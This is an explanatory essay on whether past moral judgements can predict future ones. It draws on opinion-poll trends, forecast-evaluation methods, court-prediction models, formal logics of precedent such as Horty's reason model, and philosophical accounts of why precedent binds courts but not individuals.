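# Can past moral judgements reliably predict future moral judgements?

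## What is being predicted and how a prediction can be tested

A moral judgement is a verdict by a person, an institution or a population that an act, practice or policy is right, wrong or permissible. Courts have recorded such verdicts for centuries and pollsters for decades. People who try to forecast future verdicts from these records usually either reason from precedent, using an earlier decision on particular facts as a guide to a new case, or project the historical trend of opinion forward. Both kinds of forecast concern what people will judge, not whether they will judge correctly.

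American opinion on same-sex relations could give a forecaster reasons both to trust past trends and to doubt them. The share of Americans who call gay or lesbian relations morally acceptable rose from 40% in 2001 to 71% in 2022, according to Gallup's *U.S. Support for LGBTQ+ Issues Remains Down From Peak* (2026). But it had fallen back to 62% by May 2026, and the share who thought such relations should be legal, an older series in Gallup's *LGBTQ+ Rights*, dropped twelve points between May and July 2003.

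### Whose judgement

The Gallup series measures a population's moral judgements. A forecaster might instead want to predict one person's next verdict or an institution's next decision, and skill at predicting one of these three may not help with the others.

Predictions about a single person use that person's earlier verdicts as evidence, but those verdicts are noisy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Reasoning* (2003) reports that people's answers to hypothetical moral cases shift with the order in which they meet the cases, and that this is also true of professional philosophers. Someone who knew a philosopher's principles perfectly, but not which case came first, would still mispredict some of the philosopher's answers.

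An institution such as a court has a fixed procedure, a small number of deciders, written reasons and often a doctrine of standing by its earlier decisions (stare decisisis). Its decision is also made up of individual votes, so a forecast can be tested against both the outcome and each vote. The model in *Predicting the Behavior of the Supreme Court of the United States* (2014) made forecasts for 7,700 cases and for more than 68,000 votes by individual justices. If a model forecasts a nine to zero decision and the court decides the same way by five to four, the forecast is right about the outcome but wrong about four of the nine votes.

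Predicting a population's opinion years ahead means predicting a percentage. That percentage can change because people change their minds, because younger people replace older ones, or because one group changes its views while the rest keep theirs. Gallup, for example, attributes most of the recent fall in acceptance to Republicans. The percentage can also stay the same while many individuals change their minds. If a tenth of the population switches from approval to disapproval and another tenth switches the other way, the percentage does not change, but a prediction that everyone would repeat their last answer would be wrong for one person in five.

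### New cases and new standards

A school that has excused three pupils for attending funerals will probably excuse a fourth. This predicts a new case from old ones judged by the same standards. Predicting whether the school will still treat absence as an offence in twenty years means predicting the standards themselves, and any evidence for that lies in how they have changed before. *PILOT* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) builds this distinction into a system for predicting the outcomes of legal cases. One module retrieves relevant precedents, and another accounts for how legal principles change over time, since an early case may belong to a different legal context.

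Success on new cases is weak evidence of success under new standards. *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* (2026) tested whether nine large language models (programs that produce text after training on a great deal of it) could use a case's dates to work out which version of the law governed it. All nine scored above 70% on cases under the newer law and below 25% on cases under the earlier law, so a test containing only newer-law cases would have missed the problem. Depending on the model, between 69% and 94% of the errors came from applying the newer Civil Code to a case that an older statute governed.

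The comparison with moral forecasting is loose, because the models were choosing between known laws rather than predicting anything. If anything, their task was easier than forecasting moral opinion, which requires anticipating a standard that nobody has written down yet. The legislature had already changed the law, and both versions existed in writing.

The speed of change on one issue also doesn't carry over to the next. Ridenour, Schmitt and Norrander observe in *Change, Continuity and Partisan Sorting on Moral Issues* that in the late twentieth century American attitudes to abortion were mostly stable while opinion on gay rights quickly became more liberal. A forecaster who applied a general liberal trend to both issues would have done badly on abortion. In *Will Americans Ever Be Progressive on Social and Moral Issues*, DiMaggio forecast each issue separately, looking about ten years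 ahead. He expected no progressive shift on two issues where opinion had been static, and he projected from the trend since 2000 that gay marriage would have majority support by 2015 and a strong majority by 2020. Gallup measured 71% support in 2022, so the projection of a strong majority looks sound, but it is only one forecast, on an issue where support happened to keep rising until after the target date.

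### Predicting a view and having reason to hold it

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes moral reasoning as responsible thinking about what one ought to do. A forecaster instead predicts what someone will judge. For example, a person can believe that a court will very probably permit something while thinking that the court will be wrong.

The legal scholar Ilya Somin considered what this means for his own opinions, in a passage that the economist Robin Hanson discusses in *Info Has No Trend*. Somin named three subjects on which later generations might well disagree with him: forced labour, the death penalty and animal rights. He expected forced labour to gain acceptance, but this did not make him doubt his view, since that acceptance "will say little about its rightness". The turn against the death penalty gave him some pause, because so many people were making it without an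 obvious selfish motive. He was least sure of his views on animals, and suspected that he was biased because he likes to eat meat. He doubted his views only when he had a guess about why other people were changing their minds, or why he had not changed his, and not because of the forecasts alone.

Hanson goes further and argues that a predictable moral trend is evidence against the idea that people are learning something. If people revise their moral views because they acquire new information, then someone who already knows that tomorrow's information will favour a view has reason to favour it today. For example, a person who thinks she is equally likely to end up 80% or 40% confident in a view should be 60% confident now, and she cannot predict which way she will move. Share prices are roughly unpredictable for the same reason. *Testing Moral Progress* argues that rational learning should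 make expectations follow a random walk, a path whose next step nobody can predict, whereas recent moral change mostly shows steady trends. Hanson infers that something other than information is driving the change, and suggests rising wealth and longer lives as possible causes.

The spread of a moral view can be predictable even when the view is correct. Suppose the evidence already supports the view, but most people are biased against it, some more strongly than others. As more evidence accumulates, it overcomes stronger biases, and the few who accepted the view early can foresee that it will spread. However, this explanation is only available to someone who has independent grounds for thinking the view well supported, and those grounds justify the view without any help from the forecast. Even a good forecast is not by itself a reason to adopt the view it predicts. It may also be useful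 to people who want to stop that view from spreading. One contributor to the discussion *Predicting future (hopefully wiser and better-informed) values for moral antirealists* worries that values may not be evolving towards anything wiser, and would forecast them to change their course.

### What a reliable forecast has to do

Moral opinion usually moves slowly, so a method that misses by two points may still do worse than repeating the last poll, which might miss by one. The minimum test is therefore whether a method beats the no-change forecast, the prediction that later judgements will equal the latest ones observed. *Predicting how US public opinion on moral issues will change* (Strimling, Vartanova and Eriksson, 2022) uses this forecast as its benchmark for the General Social Survey, which normally asks Americans about a wide range of moral issues every two years. Court predictions need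 a slightly different baseline because a single previous case is a poor guide to the next. *A General Approach for Predicting the Behavior of the Supreme Court* (2016) uses one built from a window of recent outcomes.

A forecast should also get both the direction and the size of a change right. Guessing gets the direction right about half the time, and a forecast that gets it right can still be less accurate than predicting no change. For example, if support is at 60%, a forecaster predicts 70% and the next reading is 61%, the forecaster got the direction right but missed by nine points, while a forecast of no change would have missed by one.

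Mean squared deviation (MSD) measures forecast error by averaging the squared gaps between forecast and outcome, so lower values are better.

Forecasts of 60% and 40% differ from outcomes of 63% and 36% by 3 and 4 percentage points. The mean of the squared differences (MSD) is therefore (3² + 4²) / 2 = 12.5.

Squaring gives large misses more weight. Gaps of 3 and 4 percentage points have an MSD of 12.5, while gaps of 0 and 7 have an MSD of 24.5, even though both pairs add up to 7. Taking the square root converts the MSD back to percentage points, so an MSD of 12.5 corresponds to a typical miss of about 3.5 points.

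Trend forecasts, which assume that opinion will keep moving in the direction and at the speed of the past, run into a difficulty of arithmetic. A share that gains ten points a decade will eventually pass 100%. Strimling and colleagues avoid this by working in log-odds (also called the logit), the logarithm of the share who agree divided by the share who do not. In symbols, logit(*y*) = log(*y* / (1 − *y*)). The trend forecast adds the same amount of log-odds for each unit of time and then converts the result back to a percentage:

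logit(*y* at time *T* + *τ*) = logit(*y* at time *T*) + *c* × *τ*

Here *T* is the date the forecast is made, *τ* is the time from *T* to the date being predicted, and *c* is the drift the forecaster estimated from past data. When *c* is zero, this is the no-change forecast.

A rise from 60% to 70% in ten years increases the log-odds by 0.44, from 0.41 to 0.85. Four more increases of 0.44 would bring the log-odds to 2.61, or 93%, whereas four more increases of ten percentage points would give 110%.

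Forecasters should also say how unsure they are, and their stated uncertainty should match their error rate. About 80% of the events to which a forecaster gives an 80% chance should happen. If a forecaster publishes a hundred ranges, each with a stated 90% chance of containing the outcome, and only seventy contain it, the forecaster is overconfident, however close the central estimates were. Court models often allow this check because they produce probabilities. For example, the model in *Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation* (2026) assigns a probability to each of three possible outcomes whenever someone files a new document in a case.

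These scores are hard to interpret without a time horizon. When Strimling and colleagues applied the no-change forecast to 63 moral opinions, its MSD was 8.6 over the two years from 2016 to 2018 and 44.9 over the eight years from 2010 to 2018, or typical misses of about three and seven points. They argue that a method that identifies a real and constant pressure on opinion should do better over long spans than short ones, because the pressure accumulates while sampling error does not, and the effect of single events fades. Absolute errors can grow with the horizon even as such a method's advantage over the no-change forecast increases. The argument depends on the pressure staying constant, an assumption that could be false for any given issue.

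### Keeping the answers hidden

It is easy to fit a curve to outcomes that are already known. In a time-ordered test, the tester gives the method only data from before a certain date and scores its predictions against what came after.

The forecaster sees only the figures for 2002 (50%) and 2010 (58%). Extending the trend in log-odds gives a forecast of 66% for 2018, while assuming no change gives 58%. The actual 2018 figure, revealed after the forecasts are made, is 63%, so the squared error is 9 for the trend forecast and 25 for the no-change forecast.

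A curve fitted to all three readings would pass closer to 63%, but only because that reading was used to fit it. The result of a single comparison like this one could also be luck, so testers repeat the comparison across many issues and from several starting dates. Strimling and colleagues forecast the 2018 survey results starting from 2010, 2012, 2014 and 2016.

Researchers who study courts do much the same. The 2014 Supreme Court model trained on decisions from 1946 to 1953 and then predicted sixty years of later cases in order, using only information from before each decision. *How Much is a Human Right Worth?* (2026), a study of damages awards in human-rights cases, keeps the latest 20% of judgments for the final test. *Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation* trains its model on the earliest 80% of cases and compares each case only with similar ones that courts had resolved before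 it began. A random split would let a model train on a 2015 ruling and then be tested on one from 2010.

Later information can still enter a test in less obvious ways. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (2022) warns that routine data preparation can introduce it. Smoothing, for instance, may blend a 2010 figure with the 2012 figure next to it. Hindsight can also improve a baseline's results, not only a model's. *A General Approach for Predicting the Behavior of the Supreme Court* set the length of its baseline's window using the whole record, and suggests that this helped the baseline beat the model in the early years, before the model had enough data to overtake it.

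Language models pose a harder problem, because the outcome may already be in their training data. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) calls this parametric leakage and notes that cleaning the test data does not remove it. For example, a model asked to forecast American opinion in 2015 may be drawing on training text about that year.

The safest course is to publish the forecast before anyone has seen the outcome. Strimling and colleagues did this for 102 opinions ahead of the General Social Survey's 2020 wave. But the test was not clean, because the pandemic delayed the survey until 2021 and replaced in-person interviews with a web questionnaire, and the response rate fell from 60% to 17%. Some of the change between the two waves may therefore reflect who answered.

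## How a precedent decides a new case

An earlier decision helps a forecaster only if it makes some later decisions less likely than others. Courts that follow precedent try to be consistent with their past decisions, but legal theorists disagree about what consistency requires. This disagreement matters for prediction because the same precedent can settle most new cases under one theory and almost none under another.

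Suppose an ethics panel rules on whether professionals may disclose secrets confided to them. Two factors count for disclosure: serious harm threatens someone (*d1*), and nobody can reach the secret's owner to ask (*d2*). Two count against: the professional explicitly promised silence (*k1*), and disclosure would humiliate the owner (*k2*). In the only case the panel has decided so far, serious harm threatened someone, nobody could reach the owner, and the professional had explicitly promised silence. The panel ruled for disclosure and gave the threatened harm as its reason.

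### Rule, result or ranking

On the rule model, the panel laid down a rule that requires disclosure if serious harm threatens someone. In its strict form, the rule governs every later case that fits it, unless a later panel has the authority to overrule the decision. It would therefore require disclosure even if this would humiliate the owner, which the first panel never had to consider.

Many theorists find this too rigid and allow later courts to narrow a rule. The legal philosophers Joseph Raz and A. W. B. Simpson say that the later court may only add restrictions to the rule, and that the narrowed rule must still produce the original outcome in the original case. The panel could add "unless disclosure would humiliate the owner", since humiliation played no part in the first case, but not "unless the professional promised silence", because the professional in that case had promised silence.

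Under the result model, a precedent binds a later panel only if the new case is at least as strong for disclosure as the old one, whatever reason the first panel gave. The new case must have every factor for disclosure that the old case had and no factor against disclosure that the old case lacked. Lawyers call this reasoning *a fortiori*. Mullins (2026), in *Distinguishing and Reinterpreting in the Reason Model of Precedent*, connects the result model with Arthur Goodhart's older argument that a precedent's authority lies in its material facts and its outcome, not in the words the judges used to justify it.

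On the reason model, the first panel established that threatened harm outweighs a promise. Later panels must respect this ranking but may weigh anything it leaves out. The legal philosopher Grant Lamond proposed the idea, and the philosopher John Horty formalized it. Horty also proved that his formal version of the narrowing account permits exactly the same decisions as the reason model.

### Horty's reason model

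Each factor in the model counts for one side only, and always for the same side. A reason is a set of factors that all favour one side. A case consists of the facts *X* (the set of factors present), a rule *R* → *s*, and the outcome *s*. The reason *R* may contain only factors that were present in the case and that favour the outcome. The panel's case is therefore:

*X* = {*d1*, *d2*, *k1*}; rule: {*d1*} → disclosure; outcome: disclosure

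Every case induces a priority ordering on reasons. Let *U* be a reason for the losing side and *V* a reason for the winning side. The case ranks *V* above *U*, written *U* < *V*, when both of these hold (⊆ means "is contained in"):

*U* ⊆ *X* and *R* ⊆ *V*

In words, every factor in *U* was present in the case and favoured the losing side, and *V* contains every factor the decider relied on to reach the outcome. The panel's decision gives {*k1*} < {*d1*}. It also gives {*k1*} < {*d1*, *d2*}, because adding a factor that favours disclosure cannot weaken the reason to disclose.

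A case base is a set of decided cases, and its ordering collects the rankings from all of them. The case base is inconsistent if its ordering contains both *U* < *V* and *V* < *U* for some pair of reasons. If the case base is consistent, a court may decide a new case for a given reason as long as adding the decision keeps it consistent. If only one outcome passes this test, the case base forces that outcome. If both pass, the case is open.

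Suppose the next case has *d1* and *k1*. A panel that wanted to protect the secret could cite only the promise, and doing so would add {*d1*} < {*k1*}, which contradicts the first decision. The precedent therefore forces disclosure, even though this time somebody could reach the owner. Now suppose the case also has *k2*. The panel could protect the secret because of the humiliation, or because of both the humiliation and the promise. The first case did not rank *d1* against either reason, because *k2* was absent from it, so the panel may decide either way.

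Prakken's *A Formal Analysis of some Factor- and Precedent-based Accounts of Precedential Constraint* proves that, in a consistent case base, a precedent forces its outcome in a new case exactly when the new case has every factor in the precedent's reason and no opposing factor that the precedent lacked. For the panel's case, this means that *d1* must be present and *k2* absent.

Nine combinations of the four factors have at least one factor on each side. The table shows which models require disclosure in each combination, given the one precedent.

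| | *k1* only | *k2* only | *k1* and *k2* |
|---|---|---|---|
| *d1* only | strict rule, reason | strict rule | strict rule |
| *d2* only | none | none | none |
| *d1* and *d2* | strict rule, reason, result | strict rule | strict rule |

The strict rule settles six of the nine situations, the reason model two and the result model one. A forecaster who used the strict rule would get four more predictions from this precedent than one who used the reason model, but all four concern humiliation, which the panel has never weighed against anything.

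### Following and distinguishing

The panel adds to the ordering whichever way it decides the open case with *d1*, *k1* and *k2*. If it follows the precedent and orders disclosure because of the threatened harm, it adds {*k1*, *k2*} < {*d1*}. Threatened harm then outweighs both opposing factors together, so after this one decision the reason model forces disclosure in all six situations that include *d1*, as the strict rule does.

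The panel can also distinguish the precedent, declining to follow it because the new case differs in a relevant way. If the panel protects the secret because of the humiliation, it adds {*d1*} < {*k2*}, which is consistent with the earlier ranking of harm above a promise, so that ranking still stands. The case base then settles four of the nine situations, two for disclosure and two for secrecy. If the panel cites the humiliation and the promise jointly, it adds only {*d1*} < {*k1*, *k2*}, and the case base settles three.

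A panel that protected the secret because of the promise alone would contradict the first decision. In the reason model, a court that contradicts a precedent overrules it rather than distinguishing it. To distinguish a precedent, the court must cite a reason that includes at least one factor the precedent lacked.

Mullins illustrates this with an invented dispute about animals on aircraft. A court once held that an airline could refuse a passenger's pet crocodile as a safety or hygiene risk, even though the crocodile was on a leash or in a cage. A second passenger now wants to bring a dog. The dog also poses a risk and is also restrained, but it is her assistance animal. The court can rule for her on the ground that the dog is an assistance animal, but not on the ground that it is restrained, even though she would win either way, because the crocodile was restrained too and its owner lost.

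Because panels are free to distinguish a precedent, the order and reasoning of their decisions matter. Two panels could inherit the same precedent and face the same open case, and one could follow the precedent while the other distinguished it. Both would have respected the record, but they would then have to give opposite answers to the next owner who faced humiliation. A forecaster who knew only the original precedent could not have predicted which panel would follow it. After the open case, each panel's next decision is easier to predict, provided the panel keeps to its own ranking.

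### Precedents that conflict

Horty's basic test assumes that the existing record is consistent, but real records often are not. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (2025) gives an example using the result model. One plaintiff wins, and then another loses despite having more factors in her favour and fewer against. A third case can then be at least as strong for the plaintiff as the first and at least as strong for the defendant as the second, so the record requires both outcomes for that case.

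The reason model also fails when the case base is already inconsistent. No decision can then make it consistent, so the test would forbid every decision. Canavotto's *Precedential Constraint Derived from Inconsistent Case Bases* develops a remedy that Horty had suggested, which requires only that courts add no new inconsistency to the case base.

Her example concerns taxpayers who want to move their fiscal domicile abroad. Mr A had a permanent job in the foreign country but had spent only a month there, and he lost because of the short stay. Mrs B had the same kind of job and short stay, but had also opened a bank account there. She won because of the job. These rulings conflict because the first court ranked the short stay above the job and the second did the reverse. The second court could have avoided the conflict by citing the bank account together with the job. Mr C then applies with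 a permanent job and a short stay, but he still owns a house in his home country.

Canavotto shows that Mr C must lose. Mr A's case established that a job is not enough to outweigh a short stay. Mrs B's case supports the opposite result, but she had no house at home, so her case does not establish that a job outweighs a short stay and a house together. A ruling for Mr C would therefore add a new conflict to the record, unlike a ruling against him.

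Canavotto also proves that at least one decision is always permissible under her test, however inconsistent the record, so a court never faces contradictory requirements. Some cases remain open, with precedents supporting and contradicting both outcomes. She suggests preferring a decision over its rival when fewer precedents contradict it and at least as many support it. A forecaster could use this as a rough rule for guessing outcomes, but Canavotto offers it as guidance for courts and does not test whether they decide that way.

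Counting precedents also treats them all as equal, which a legal system does not. *When Precedents Clash* (Di Florio, Dong and Rotolo, 2024) adds the date of each decision and the rank of the court that made it. In its main example, modelled on the civil courts of England and Wales, the High Court faces a new case to which three earlier decisions apply, two favouring the plaintiff and one the defendant. However, the Supreme Court has since overruled one of the plaintiff's precedents, and the Court of Appeal decided the other without taking account of that ruling. Lawyers call a decision made in ignorance of binding authority *per incuriam*, and it does not bind later courts. Only the defendant's precedent remains, so on the paper's definitions the High Court should find for the defendant, although a simple count would favour the plaintiff.

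This method needs an agreed hierarchy and a record of what has replaced what. Without them, a forecaster who finds two conflicting precedents may have no principled way to discard either.

### Does the reason model collapse into the result model?

The reason model settles more cases than the result model because it gives weight to the reason the earlier court stated. Critics have found two ways in which it can end up settling no more cases than the result model.

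One argument starts from the common judicial practice of reinterpreting a precedent's reason more narrowly. Suppose the ethics panel faces the case with only *d1* and *k1*, in which somebody can reach the owner, and wants to protect the secret. It has no new opposing factor to cite, but it could declare that the first panel had really relied on both the threatened harm and the impossibility of asking the owner. This replaces the reason {*d1*} with {*d1*, *d2*}, so the precedent no longer applies to the new case. The precedent now settles one situation instead of two, the same as under the result model.

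Mullins calls this restrictive reinterpretation, and proves that the reason model reduces to the result model if courts may do it without limit. Courts do this in practice. English law once had a doctrine of common employment, under which a worker injured by a colleague could hold the colleague liable but not the employer. Before the doctrine was abolished, the House of Lords avoided it by reading the earlier cases as applying only where both employees had worked in the same enterprise or activity. The American legal realist Karl Llewellyn described the extreme version, in which a court confines a precedent to its particular facts.

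Horty replies that such a court has implicitly overruled the precedent rather than distinguished it. Mullins largely agrees, and treats the practice as a limited form of overruling. The later court cannot change the earlier case's facts or outcome, or add to its reason a factor that was absent from that case. Mullins also proves that any outcome the result model required before the reinterpretation is still required afterwards. He then argues for further limits on when courts may reinterpret, under which the two models would still differ in practice even though they can coincide in principle.

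This reply preserves the distinction between distinguishing and overruling, but it is less helpful to a forecaster, who needs to know how often courts reinterpret precedents, whatever the reinterpretation is called. If a court regularly rewrites the reasons in its old cases, those reasons add little to a prediction based on the facts and outcomes.

The second way the two models can collapse into one depends on how people describe a case. In the example, the panel may well think that being able to ask the owner is a reason to keep the secret, at least until somebody has asked. If so, the absence of *d2* is a factor against disclosure. The case with *d1* and *k1* then contains an opposing factor that the precedent lacked, and the panel can distinguish the case from the precedent in the ordinary way. If each factor's absence counted for the other side, no case could lose a factor for disclosure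 without gaining one against, and the two models would always agree.

Not every absence works like this. Mullins points to trade-secrets disputes, where a defendant's bribing the plaintiff's employee is a reason to find for the plaintiff, but the absence of a bribe is not a reason to find for the defendant. Omissions from the record are also a problem. If an old judgment does not mention whether anyone could reach the owner, a later reader cannot assume that nobody could. Prakken reports Horty's suggestion that people should decide separately for each factor whether to treat its omission from the record as absence.

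The problem is worse for facts that come in degrees, which the literature calls dimensions. If the harm threatened in a new case is slightly less serious than the harm in the precedent, the reason to disclose is weaker. The fact that the harm is only this serious is also a reason against disclosure that the precedent lacked. Broughton (2025), in *Weakening the Plaintiff's Case Without Strengthening the Defendant's*, explains why the reason and result models become indistinguishable once cases include dimensions, and shows that they can be made to coincide even with plain factors.

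Horty has proposed several repairs. A recent one strengthens the ordering that a decision induces, so that some rulings count as inconsistent with a precedent even though they rest on new reasons. Prakken's alternative requires people to specify only which side each change in a dimension helps. It is less expressive than Horty's versions but arguably easier to apply.

These repairs make it possible to distinguish the models, but a forecaster cannot learn from them which version a given court or person follows. The version affects how many cases a precedent settles. In the example, it determines whether the panel's ruling covers an owner who can be reached.

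### From consistent decisions to likely ones

The reason model identifies which decisions would be consistent with a record. To predict a decision, a forecaster must also assume that the decider wants to be consistent and will not overrule. Courts have institutional reasons to meet that assumption, but how often their decisions can be forecast is an empirical question, and whether morality has binding precedents at all is a separate one. In open cases, the model permits both outcomes and gives no probability for either, so a forecaster who treats them as equally likely is adding another assumption.

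Open cases can also greatly outnumber forced ones. *Using Issues to Explain Legal Decisions* (2021) considers a scheme with 26 factors for trade-secrets disputes. Each factor is either present or absent, so there are 2²⁶ (about 67 million) possible cases, and a lawyer can nearly always point to a difference between a new case and a precedent. Suppose that 13 of the factors favour each side and that a court relied on two of them to overcome three opposing ones. To fall under that precedent, a new case must have both of the factors the court relied on and none of the other ten opposing factors. Each of these twelve requirements halves the number of qualifying cases, so the precedent settles one in every 4,096 possible cases.

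The share of actual disputes could be much higher, because real cases cluster around familiar combinations of facts. Forecasters can also divide a case into smaller questions. *Using Issues to Explain Legal Decisions* splits the trade-secrets scheme into issues that each depend on at most five elements, and so have at most 32 possible combinations. Fewer than 150 suitable precedents could then resolve every issue, even under the result model. An earlier system for such disputes used more than 180 cases, so a record that large is realistic. But dividing cases this way only works if people agree on how to do it.

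Predicting an open case from the precedent it most resembles takes more than the model provides, as Prakken's trade-secrets example shows. In one precedent, the plaintiff had taken security measures, the defendant obtained the secret by deception, and the plaintiff won. In another, the plaintiff lost although the defendant had bribed an employee. In both, the information was obtainable elsewhere and the plaintiff had disclosed it to outsiders. The new case involves bribery, security measures, disclosure to outsiders and a product that competitors could reverse-engineer.

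This case differs from the plaintiff's precedent in that there was no deception and reverse-engineering is possible. It differs from the defendant's precedent in that the plaintiff took security measures and the information was not obtainable elsewhere. Neither set of differences contains the other, and Prakken proves that this is always true when two precedents with opposite outcomes both differ from the new case in relevant ways. The model does not weight the differences, so someone has to judge which matter more.

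The model also takes the factors as given. A panel must already know whether the harm in front of it counts as serious, and its members may disagree about exactly that. Each factor must also always favour the same side. One generation might treat a secret's owner holding public office as a reason to protect the secret, and the next might treat it as a reason to disclose it. The later panel would then be using a different set of factors, and nobody could have predicted the change using the ordering built from the old cases.

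If a new case contains a factor that no earlier case did, and the factor favours the side that won the precedent, the precedent still forces its outcome. If the factor favours the other side, the case becomes open, however trivial or grave the factor is. Suppose disclosure would expose the owner to violent reprisals, which the panel has never had to consider. The precedent about harm and promises no longer settles the case, and the record doesn't show how much weight the panel will give to the reprisals.

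Forecasters can sometimes do better by using facts that the model leaves out. Broughton notes that learning a defendant bribed nobody generally raises the probability of the defendant winning, even if it gives the court no reason to rule that way.

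## Whether past moral judgements bind later ones

A court that follows precedent has a reason to repeat an earlier decision even when it thinks that decision was wrong, whereas a person who concludes that she judged wrongly can simply change her mind. The legal philosopher Grant Lamond draws this contrast in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning*. This difference limits how far models of precedent can help forecast moral judgements, because those models assume a decider who is trying to stay consistent with past decisions.

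Suppose a manager decided last year that it was wrong to read an employee's messages, even to investigate a theft. If the question comes up again, she will probably give the same answer, but only because she still thinks it is right. Lamond says people use their past decisions as a short cut and reopen the question if they start to doubt the answer. If a colleague points out that her new verdict clashes with an old one, that prompts her to think again. She may then decide that the old verdict was a mistake, or stand by both without knowing how to reconcile them.

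Lamond explains the difference using two kinds of authority. A decision has theoretical authority if the way the deciders reached it is good evidence that it is correct, for example because they had plenty of time and heard the best arguments. It has practical authority if the decision itself helps to make the law what it is. A person's earlier verdict normally has no practical authority, but it can have theoretical authority, since she may have thought harder about the question then than she can now.

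In everyday argument, people sometimes treat a past decision as binding. *Why Precedent in Law (and Elsewhere) is Not Totally (or Even Substantially) About Analogy* distinguishes precedent from analogy, both in law and in ordinary argument. People using an analogy look for an earlier case that will help them make the best decision now, whereas people following a precedent treat the earlier decision as binding. A child who protests that her brother could stay out until ten at her age is claiming that her parents are bound by what they decided for him, whether or not ten is a sensible hour. But her argument works, if it does, because her parents are deciding how to treat their children, and it would have no force against a parent who had changed his mind about the death penalty.

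### Why courts repeat decisions they think mistaken

One reason to follow precedent is that courts should treat like cases alike. Lamond argues that this supports repeating a sound decision but not a mistaken one. If a litigant won when she should have lost, a later litigant in the same position is not entitled to win too, and if she lost when she should have won, that is no reason to wrong someone else. Equality matters most when the legal arguments leave more than one outcome open. For instance, when someone innocently buys stolen goods, the buyer and the original owner may have equally good claims. Some legal systems favour the buyer and others the owner, and a court that has favoured one would be unfair to favour the other in the next case.

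Fairness can also give people a reason to follow their past moral decisions about how to treat others. If a teacher could reasonably have accepted or refused a late essay, and she accepted it, fairness gives her a reason to accept the next one, unless she now thinks that accepting the first was wrong. Many moral judgements, such as an opinion about a war that ended centuries ago, aren't decisions about how to treat anyone, so fairness gives no reason to repeat them.

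People also plan around what courts have decided, and it can be unfair to disappoint them if their expectations are legitimate. Lamond points out that a past decision does not create a legitimate expectation on its own. A company that buys stationery in January may lead the supplier to hope for another order, but it has no obligation to place one. Expectations about courts are legitimate because courts have a practice of following their past decisions, so those expectations cannot justify the practice.

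Individuals can create expectations too. If a woman assures a friend that she would never report him for working while claiming benefits, his reliance on that assurance may give her a reason to keep quiet, but it is not evidence that keeping quiet was right. A forecaster might therefore correctly predict that she will stay quiet even though her opinion changes.

The best argument for following even mistaken decisions is that it makes courts predictable. Judges are numerous, make mistakes and disagree about values, so if each of them decided every question afresh, nobody could plan around the law. Lamond uses the legal scholar Melvin Eisenberg's term *replicability* for outsiders' ability to work out how a case is likely to be decided, using the legal materials, the accepted ways of reasoning and the judges' general culture. He thinks predictability justifies following some mistaken decisions,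 although courts must weigh it against the wrong done by keeping a bad rule.

Precedent also limits the power of individual judges. Stevens (2020), in *Setting Precedents Without Making Norms?*, discusses a California case, *Dillon v. Legg*, in which a mother and her daughter saw a car kill the mother's other child. Both sued for emotional distress. The existing rule covered only people who were in danger themselves, which included the daughter but not the mother. The court thought this arbitrary and allowed the mother's claim, but it gave later courts a list of considerations instead of a new rule. A dissenting judge asked how close a claimant would now have to be to the accident, and how closely related to the victim. Stevens reads him as fearing that litigants could no longer form reliable expectations and would depend on each judge's own assessment.

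Stevens argues that courts can sometimes justify leaving the law this open. But she accepts the ideal behind the complaint, that people should be able to foresee how officials will treat them without studying the officials' characters, commitments and biases.

These last two grounds apply to a hospital ethics committee or a professional body, whose rulings affect people who cannot choose who decides. They hardly apply to most moral judgements by individuals. Few people plan their lives around a neighbour's opinion of euthanasia, and she has no power over them that her past opinions could restrain. A forecaster who wants to predict her opinion must therefore study her character, which the rule of law is supposed to make unnecessary for predicting rulings.

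The duty to follow precedent may thus belong to particular roles. *Roles and the Moral Practice of Precedent* (Van Wees, 2023) uses the moral importance of roles to explain why lower courts follow higher ones and when judges may distinguish or overrule a precedent. The duty is also controversial within law. *Partnering with the Dead to Govern the Unborn* (2023) looks to Edmund Burke, the eighteenth-century defender of tradition, for reasons judges should follow precedents they disagree with, and concludes that every argument it finds there has some philosophical drawback.

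The law does little to enforce the duty to follow precedent, whatever justifies that duty. In *Why Precedent Works*, Barber (2023) points out that a judge who wants to escape a precedent can misread it, recite it while applying a different rule, or shape the findings of fact so that it no longer applies, and would face few sanctions. Barber thinks judges comply mainly because they belong to groups, such as their own court and the wider profession, that expect them to argue from precedent and criticize them when they don't. People also accuse friends and politicians of inconsistency, but they often accept "I was wrong before" as an answer from a friend. A lower court cannot justify departing from a higher court's decision by saying that the decision was wrong.

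### Casuistry, integrity and reflective equilibrium

Some philosophers give past cases a large part in moral reasoning. In *The Abuse of Casuistry* (1988), Albert Jonsen and Stephen Toulmin defended casuistry, which resolves moral questions by comparing them with cases whose answers are already clear. On their account, people start from paradigm cases that hardly anyone disputes, such as an unprovoked killing, then judge harder ones, such as killing in self-defence or in war, by how closely they resemble the paradigm. Both men had worked with an American commission on research ethics in the 1970s, and they reported that its members could often agree on particular cases while disagreeing about the principles behind them.

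People can hold a verdict on a particular case more firmly than a moral theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on moral reasoning notes that they may reject a theory because they cannot accept what it implies about a particular case. But a paradigm case does not bind anyone as a legal precedent does. Someone presented with a moral analogy can reply that the same reasoning applies, that the cases differ, or, Lamond adds, that the original verdict was wrong. A court with no power to overrule cannot give that last reply. Casuistry therefore supports forecasts only while people still accept the verdict on the paradigm case.

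The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin gave the past more authority. He argued that a judge should look for the principles that best fit and justify the law's past decisions as a whole, and decide the new case by them. The judge may treat some past decisions as mistakes, which then lose what Dworkin called their "gravitational force", meaning their influence on cases beyond those their wording covers.

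Most defenders of coherence in law value it for its benefits, such as predictability. Lamond's *Notes to Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning* (2006) names Dworkin's arguments about *integrity* as a notable exception. In *Law's Empire* (1986), Dworkin argued that a government should treat all its citizens according to one coherent set of principles. He imagined a law that banned abortion only for women born in even years. Such a law would give each side half of what it wanted, yet most people would find it unacceptable, and Dworkin thought integrity explained why.

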